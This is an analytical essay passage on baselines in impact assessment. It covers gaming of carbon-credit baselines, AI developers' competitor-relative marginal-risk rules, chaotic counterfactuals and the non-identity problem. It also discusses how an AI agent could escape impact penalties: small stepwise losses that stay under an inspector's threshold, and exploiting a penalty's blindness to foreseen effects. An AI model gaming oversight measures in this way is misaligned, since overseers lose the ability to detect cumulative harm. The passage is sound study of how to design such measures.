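A hypothetical plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, receives credits for destroying the waste gas, and sells them at €10 each. If waste gas amounts to 1.5% of output, the plant destroys 150 tonnes and earns about €17.6 million. If the operator lets the share rise to 3%, the plant earns twice as much with no added benefit to the atmosphere.

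To guard against this, the scheme credited waste only up to 3% of refrigerant output, and only for output up to historical levels. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) examined the plants' monitoring reports and found that some plants produced less waste gas in periods when they could earn no credits for it, and more once they could earn them again. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that, under a related scheme, every Russian project that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another industrial gas, increased its waste to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn extra credits. The timing of these changes followed the crediting rules, which makes them stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison of a handful of plants would usually be.

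Forest projects earn credits by preventing deforestation, so their baseline is a forecast of how much forest people would otherwise have cut down. In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, West, Börner and colleagues (2020) compared each of 12 projects with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas with a similar history of forest loss. The projects' baselines were consistently higher than the deforestation in these controls, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the projects had reduced forest loss.

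In 2023, West and colleagues extended the method to 26 projects in six countries. For the 18 projects with enough data, they estimated that only 5.4 million of an expected 89 million credits, about 6%, represented real reductions. Verra, which certifies most such projects, objected that the comparison areas were not similar enough. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) matched land in 40 projects with similar land elsewhere and found 47% less deforestation on the project land in the first five years.

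The two results are compatible because a project can reduce deforestation and still receive too much credit. Suppose matched land loses 100 hectares of forest and the project loses 53. The project has saved 47 hectares. But if its developer forecast a loss of 500 hectares, it receives credit for 447, nearly ten times what it saved.

A high forecast doesn't prove dishonesty. Deforestation in Brazil fell sharply after 2004, partly because of government policy, and some developers had based their forecasts on the earlier years. But developers could choose among several approved methods and reference areas. A project whose forecast happened to be high was more profitable, so it was more likely to go ahead. Baselines can therefore be too high on average even if every developer is honest.

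### Rivals' models as the baseline

AI developers face a similar temptation when they assess *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what is already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. It reports that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

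The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it published *Path to Astra*.

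Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) treats competitors' models as one of several considerations in judging the risk of misuse. Google says that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept its protection against model theft if this matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the least protective competitor.

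Meta's 2025 framework went further. Williams and colleagues report that under it, a model reached the critical threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Two equally dangerous models could each fall below that threshold because the other could enable the same scenario, as with the three suppliers of voice-cloning tools.

Each release can raise the next baseline. Suppose attackers succeed 10 times a year before any of these models exist, and a developer may release a model if it raises the current number by no more than 10%. After *n* such releases, the number of successful attacks is

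$$10 \times 1.1^n$$

which is about 26 after ten releases. Every developer followed the rule, but attacks have risen by 159%. If the developers had instead had to stay within 50% of the original 10, the fifth release would have failed.

Williams and colleagues call this slow accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a sudden version, a "race to the bottom", in which one careless developer gives all the others a reason to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's third condition limits the race. If a competitor blocks 80% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could drop from 99% to 81% but not below 80%. That is still a large drop, and the condition does nothing to prevent the slow accumulation.

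Defenders of these rules argue that a safeguard has drawbacks and should achieve something in return. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from a freely available model, blocking the request elsewhere mainly inconveniences biologists and security engineers. A careful developer may also lose customers to a careless one. Absolute risk is very hard to estimate for rare catastrophes, so a comparison may be the only measurement available.

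Whether the safeguard achieves nothing depends on the kind of risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say this is true only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For accidents, the risk depends on how many people use a model. If two chatbots each give dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, the second adds victims whenever it brings in new users. For loss of control, two models that each carry an independent 1% chance of disaster together carry about a 2% chance. Google's framework partly reflects this difference, since it doesn't list competitors' models among the considerations for deploying models that could automate AI research.

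The defense is strongest for theft, because nobody needs to steal a model if an equally capable one is free to download. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow a comparison with open models for security. It is less clear whether the code allows it for safety.

Even where the argument holds, a developer has to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. In May 2025, Anthropic had not yet established whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold, but applied the stricter protections anyway. Judging a rival's model is harder, and a developer saves money if it concludes that the rival is careless.

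Other industries compare new systems with existing ones without letting standards fall. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. When trains get safer, the next train has to meet a higher standard. The AI rules let standards fall because they compare a model with the weakest safeguards on the market instead of the best.

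### Fixing, outsourcing and multiplying baselines

The simplest safeguard is to fix the baseline before anyone can profit from moving it. The HFC-23 rules did this for refrigerant output by using the years 2000 to 2004, which were largely over before operators knew what the credits would be worth. The rules were less strict about the share of waste, and operators gamed that instead. For AI, the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts marginal risk with "static historical standards", meaning risk thresholds set at a particular time. A static standard stops each release from raising the baseline for the next, but it can also count other people's releases against a developer. In the example above, the tenth model adds 10% to the attacks but fails mostly because of what the other nine added.

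A fixed standard is also no use if the company that set it can rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends reversing what the institute calls Anthropic's "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of its safety policy, and replacing qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

Outsiders can set the baseline instead. In 2011, the board of the Clean Development Mechanism cut the creditable share of waste gas from 3% to 1%, and in 2013 the EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market. In 2023, Verra introduced a method that no longer lets developers make their own deforestation forecasts and bases the forecasts on data for the whole region. This should prevent developers from picking a convenient reference area, though Verra earns a fee on every credit it issues. No equivalent body sets baselines for all AI developers, and one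 would need access to confidential information about each company's models and safeguards.

Reporting several baselines takes less work and needs no new institution. SABench does something similar by reporting unauthorized changes under three readings of the user's permission. An AI developer could report a model's risk compared with no AI, with the models of a fixed year and with the best available rival. Readers would then see both the 10% and the 159%. But a company that publishes every figure can still base each release decision on the smallest, so it also has to say in advance which baseline it will use to decide.

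## What happens to baselines over long periods

Fixing a baseline in advance stops people from moving it, but it still gets harder to use as it ages. In the invented hospital, someone could plausibly estimate how many patients would have died in the first year without the AI system. After thirty years, small accidents may have added up until nobody can predict that world. "Without the system" may also no longer refer to one particular world, because the hospital could have replaced the system in many ways. Even if we know what that world would have been like, we may no longer have a reason to compare ours with it. Better data and models help with prediction, but not with deciding which world we mean or whether the comparison still matters.

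### The breakfast and the election

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, and the race is so close that his vote makes Alice the winner. The breakfast changed who governs, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as a high impact, since many other trivial things could have swung such a close election.

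In a chaotic process, small differences grow until two nearly identical starting points lead to unrelated outcomes. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in 10,000 becomes as large as the quantity being measured in about 13 days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten days.

Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, tested how long computed counterfactuals stay accurate. They simulated two chaotic systems and a population that grows and then levels off. They inferred the hidden disturbances from a noisy record of each, then changed the starting point and recalculated what would have happened. They moved the starting point by only 0.0001 in the chaotic systems.

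For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the calculation went wrong at around step 500 even with the correct equations and parameters. It went wrong at around step 300 with parameters estimated from the record, and at around step 10 with parameters drawn from the range the record allowed. The population model stayed close to the right answer. The reference path left out random disturbances, so some of the gap between it and the calculated path would have appeared even with perfect inference.

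Their reconstruction of what actually happened remained accurate throughout. New observations keep correcting a model of the actual world, but no one can observe the counterfactual world. So a model that fits thirty years of hospital records may still be useless for estimating how those years would have gone without the AI system.

### Coarse measurements

Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to use the coarse measurements from their switch-on proposal. Possible worlds that agree on every measurement belong to the same cell, and the penalty *R* is the largest gap between a cell's probability if the system starts and its probability if it doesn't. Comparing individual worlds instead would be uninformative, because a complete description of a world includes whether the system is running, so one of the two probabilities would always be zero.

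Suppose the only measurement is who wins the election. The system estimates that Alice has a 50.1% chance of winning if it makes breakfast and a 50.0% chance if the system never starts. *R* is then 0.001, even though the breakfast turns out to decide the election. If the system rigged the vote for Alice, *R* would be 0.5.

Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of measurements, so that a system can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. But with so many measurements, taking the maximum change in any cell's probability can miss a large effect. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells without the system, and into any of a million different cells with it. The two sets of futures have nothing in common, yet no cell's probability changes by more than one in a million. Adding up the changes over all the cells would fix this, and Armstrong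 and Levinstein leave room for other versions of the formula.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse measurements are enough, because chaos affects those too. An agent that merely moves around may change the weather. The method also relies on the system being unable to predict such effects. If the system could foresee that serving apricots for breakfast would get Alice elected and that Bob would win otherwise, the two probabilities would be 100% and 0%, and *R* would be 1, its highest possible value. A designer who lowered the penalty's weight to permit the breakfast might also permit serious side effects.

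Armstrong and Levinstein think limited foresight helps, because it separates accidental effects from planned ones. Lindner and colleagues reply that an agent needs foresight to avoid side effects, so nobody should want to limit it. They are less worried if only unusual acts, such as firing weapons, have chaotic effects, because an agent can do without such acts. For ordinary acts, they want the deviation measure to distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. That seems right, but it requires judging which changes are bad, and impact penalties were supposed to need few such judgments.

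### America without railroads

Even a perfect predictor would need to know which counterfactual world to predict. In the 1960s, the economist Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads. According to Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013), he simulated the canals that people would have built instead. He concluded that railroads had raised output per person by only a few percent. In a review of Fogel's book, the economic historian Lance Davis restates this result as a short delay in which Americans without railroads would have reached the income level of January 1, 1890 by March 31.

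The estimated effect depends on how much the counterfactual lets people adapt. Davis reports that Fogel put one part of the loss without railroads, the added cost of moving farm goods within regions, at 2.8% of national output with the existing canals and roads. The figure fell to 1.2% if Americans had built more canals and better roads. For trade between regions, Fogel kept the origins and destinations of shipments fixed, although some would almost certainly have changed.

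In *Railroads and Manufacturing*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate a much larger loss, 25% of aggregate productivity, or 22% if a proposed canal network had been built. They contrast this with Fogel's 2.7%. A later estimate from the same research, reported by NBER, a US economics research organization, is 28.0%. Since the extra canals change their figure only a little, most of the disagreement with Fogel must come from how they model the economy. In their account, some places had been using too little labor and material, and railroads helped them use more.

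Evidence could in principle settle that disagreement, which is about prediction, but it can't settle whether to allow for new canals, because that depends on the purpose of the comparison. An official planning for a sudden railroad shutdown in 1890 should leave them out, while a historian asking what the invention of railroads contributed should include them.

A hospital that has used an AI system to read scans for decades might otherwise have trained more radiologists, bought a rival product or closed its scanning department. New laws and habits would have developed around whichever it chose. If those histories would lead to 20, 35 and 60 deaths a year respectively (invented figures), "deaths without the system" has no single value until someone specifies which alternatives to allow.

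Philosophers meet this problem when they ask what people owe for old injustices. Robert Nozick proposes imagining a world without the injustice and transferring resources until the actual world resembles it. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, explains Jeremy Waldron's objection that nobody knows what people would have chosen. If slaveholders had paid the people they enslaved, the money might have grown into a large estate or been lost in bad investments. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2019* (2019) raises the question of why the imagined world should leave out only one injustice out of so many. It also points out that different people would be alive today if the injustice had not happened.

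### People who owe their existence to the act

Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, imagines a community that chooses a risky energy policy. It raises living standards slightly for two centuries, then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The *non-identity problem* arises from the following argument:

1. If your parents had not conceived you within about a month of when they did, you would never have existed.
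2. An energy policy affects whom people marry and when they conceive, so after two centuries nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy.
3. The victims' lives are worth living despite the catastrophe.
4. A life worth living is not worse for the person who has it than never existing.
5. So the risky policy makes none of the victims worse off than they would otherwise have been.
6. A choice that is worse for nobody can't be wrong.

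It follows that choosing the risky policy wasn't wrong. Parfit accepts the first five steps and rejects the sixth. To support the second step, he notes that a British miners' strike in 1974 made television end an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.

Time alone doesn't create the problem. Parfit also describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. The leak's victims would have existed even if he had checked the tank, so an ordinary counterfactual shows that he harmed them.

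Some philosophers accept the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin thinks the choice seems wrong because we confuse these cases with ordinary ones, where a poor life usually means that someone has made a person worse off. But people who understand the difference still tend to think the choice is wrong. It would also be odd if a policy became innocent just because it changed when people conceive.

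*The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit 1984) proposes comparing the people who live with the people who would otherwise have lived. If both outcomes would contain the same number of people, the worse outcome is the one whose people are worse off. Parfit tests a similar idea on two medical programs, each of which would let 1,000 more children a year be born without a certain disability. One treats pregnant women, so it benefits particular children. The other asks women to delay conception for two months, so different children are born. He judges the programs equally worthwhile.

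This principle doesn't cover choices that change how many people exist. Ranking outcomes by total well-being would cover them, but it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one.

Others reply that the victims do have a complaint. On one view, causing someone to live below a normal threshold harms her even if she could not have existed otherwise, though someone must set the threshold. On another, the policy violates her rights, but Parfit doubts that this matters much if she is glad to be alive.

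Melinda Roberts argues that before the community chose, any particular victim had only a minute chance of ever existing under either policy, so the safe policy gave that person about the same chance of existing and a better life if they did. Her reply, which critics dispute, changes the baseline from what would have happened to what someone could have expected beforehand.

In *Fact-insensitive thought experiments in climate ethics*, Tremmel (2018) objects that Parfit ignores how insignificant a climate policy is among the causes. This objection weakens the claim that the policy *gave* the victims their lives as a benefit, but it doesn't affect the fifth step, because an outcome can still depend on an insignificant cause, as it did on the breakfast.

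The formal definitions of harm offer another way to avoid the problem. If we switch to the safe policy but hold a victim's birth fixed, she escapes the catastrophe. Richens and colleagues' formula would then show a direct harm, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* would find harm if the default is a life without the catastrophe. But the safe policy would almost certainly have changed who was conceived. Holding facts fixed can also give wrong verdicts, as it did for the officer on the riverbank.

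Parfit's comparison between populations seems the most workable for judging a long-term policy, because a planner can estimate how well people will live without knowing who they will be. It is less useful to a court deciding whether one person deserves compensation. Some children born with serious disorders have sued over medical negligence, even though they would not have existed without it, and most courts have rejected such claims.

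### Empty roads and old land claims

A baseline can be clear and predictable and still be the wrong one to use. Suppose a commuter wants to know how other drivers affect her, and the baseline is a world in which they never left their garages. Her drive takes 15 minutes on those empty roads and 40 in ordinary traffic, so other drivers "delay" her by 25 minutes every day. When someone falls asleep at the wheel and blocks the road for ten minutes, the delay rises to 35. The number is correct, but 25 of those minutes come from comparing her drive with empty roads, which she has never had and can't expect, and she cares about the other ten.

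A comparison that starts just before the driver fell asleep would isolate those ten minutes. But a city deciding whether to build a railway might want to know what all the traffic costs.

Waldron argues that later circumstances can override a claim to land that settlers wrongly took, because everyone now alive has a claim to a fair share of resources. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* replies that this may defeat a claim to get the land back but not a claim to reparation for the taking. So a baseline from two centuries ago may be a poor guide to who should own the land today but still be needed to judge what the settlers' successors owe.

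### Losing one percent at a time

Frequently renewing a baseline keeps it from becoming outdated, but it also hides gradual loss. Suppose an AI system manages a forest and destroys 1% of what remains at each step. An inspector compares the forest with its state one step earlier and objects only if more than 2% has gone. The inspector never objects, but after 100 steps only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the forest is left.

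A penalty that adds up the losses does register this. If $V_t$ is the amount of forest at step *t*, and the original forest counts as 1, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} (V_{t-1} - V_t) = V_0 - V_{100} \approx 0.63$$

In the sum, every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last affect the total. The total penalty is therefore the same for 100 small losses that together amount to 63% as for a single 63% loss. If a threshold counts each small loss as zero, the total penalty for those 100 losses is also zero.

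The stepwise inaction baseline gives this total if the forest would have stayed as it was without each action. The system may still destroy the forest if it earns enough reward for doing so. A sum can also overstate the loss when the forest fluctuates. If a forest lost 1% and regained it 50 times, a measure that counts only losses would add up to 50% even though nothing was missing at the end. Thresholds filter out these fluctuations, which is a good reason to use them, but only with a fixed baseline.

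Rules that let each new AI model add a little marginal risk have the same problem as the inspector. Renewing the baseline can also lead back to the starting point, as in the tuberculosis example.

People reset their baselines even when no rule requires it. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly, who named this phenomenon "shifting baselines", described it in a 1995 article on how biologists assess changes in fish stocks. He later called it a form of collective amnesia in The Solutions Journal, because each generation measures change against the world it first knew and ignores earlier baselines. If a fish stock shrinks by 1% a year and four biologists study it in turn for 25 years each, each sees a decline of about 22%, but none sees the full decline of about 63% over the century.

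### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limited horizon | Ignores everything after a set date | Harm that arrives later |
| Discounting | Gives each later step less weight | Distant harm, even if it is predictable |
| Fixed checkpoints | Compares with the original baseline on set dates | Temporary harm between dates, and relevance as the baseline ages |
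| Comparing distributions | Compares the range of likely futures with and without the agent | Answers about particular people and events |

A limited horizon excludes the years in which prediction is hardest, but it creates an incentive to delay harm until after the horizon. With a horizon of 100 years, the leak from the technician's unchecked tank is not counted as harm, because it happens after 200 years.

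Discounting reduces the weight of later harm gradually. With the discount of 0.99 per step used earlier for inaction rollouts, harm after 100 steps counts for 37% of its size, and harm after 1,000 steps for about 0.004%. Parfit points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. He grants that distant events are often harder to predict, but thinks the connection is too loose to justify a fixed rate. Aalaila and colleagues' simulations support this, since predictions for the Lorenz system failed within 500 steps while those for the population remained usable. Someone worried about prediction should discount for uncertainty about the particular effect. That uncertainty can be small even for distant effects, such as nuclear waste remaining radioactive for thousands of years.

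An inspector who compares the shrinking forest with its original state every ten steps finds a loss of nearly 10% at the first check. But with the original state as the baseline, the system is also blamed for damage from storms and disease. Comparing the forest with how it would have been without the system avoids this, but someone has to re-estimate that counterfactual at every check, and the estimate gets less certain each time.

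Comparing distributions deals best with chaos. It can show that breakfast barely changed Alice's chances, but not whether the breakfast caused Bob to lose. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest another version that looks at a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years ahead. A very capable reasoner receives random pieces of evidence from that time until it can tell whether the system was ever switched on. The more evidence it needs, the smaller the impact. They compare a low-impact system to a 19th-century Londoner who left no trace. But if that Londoner had murdered a neighbor who also left no trace, the test would not detect the murder.
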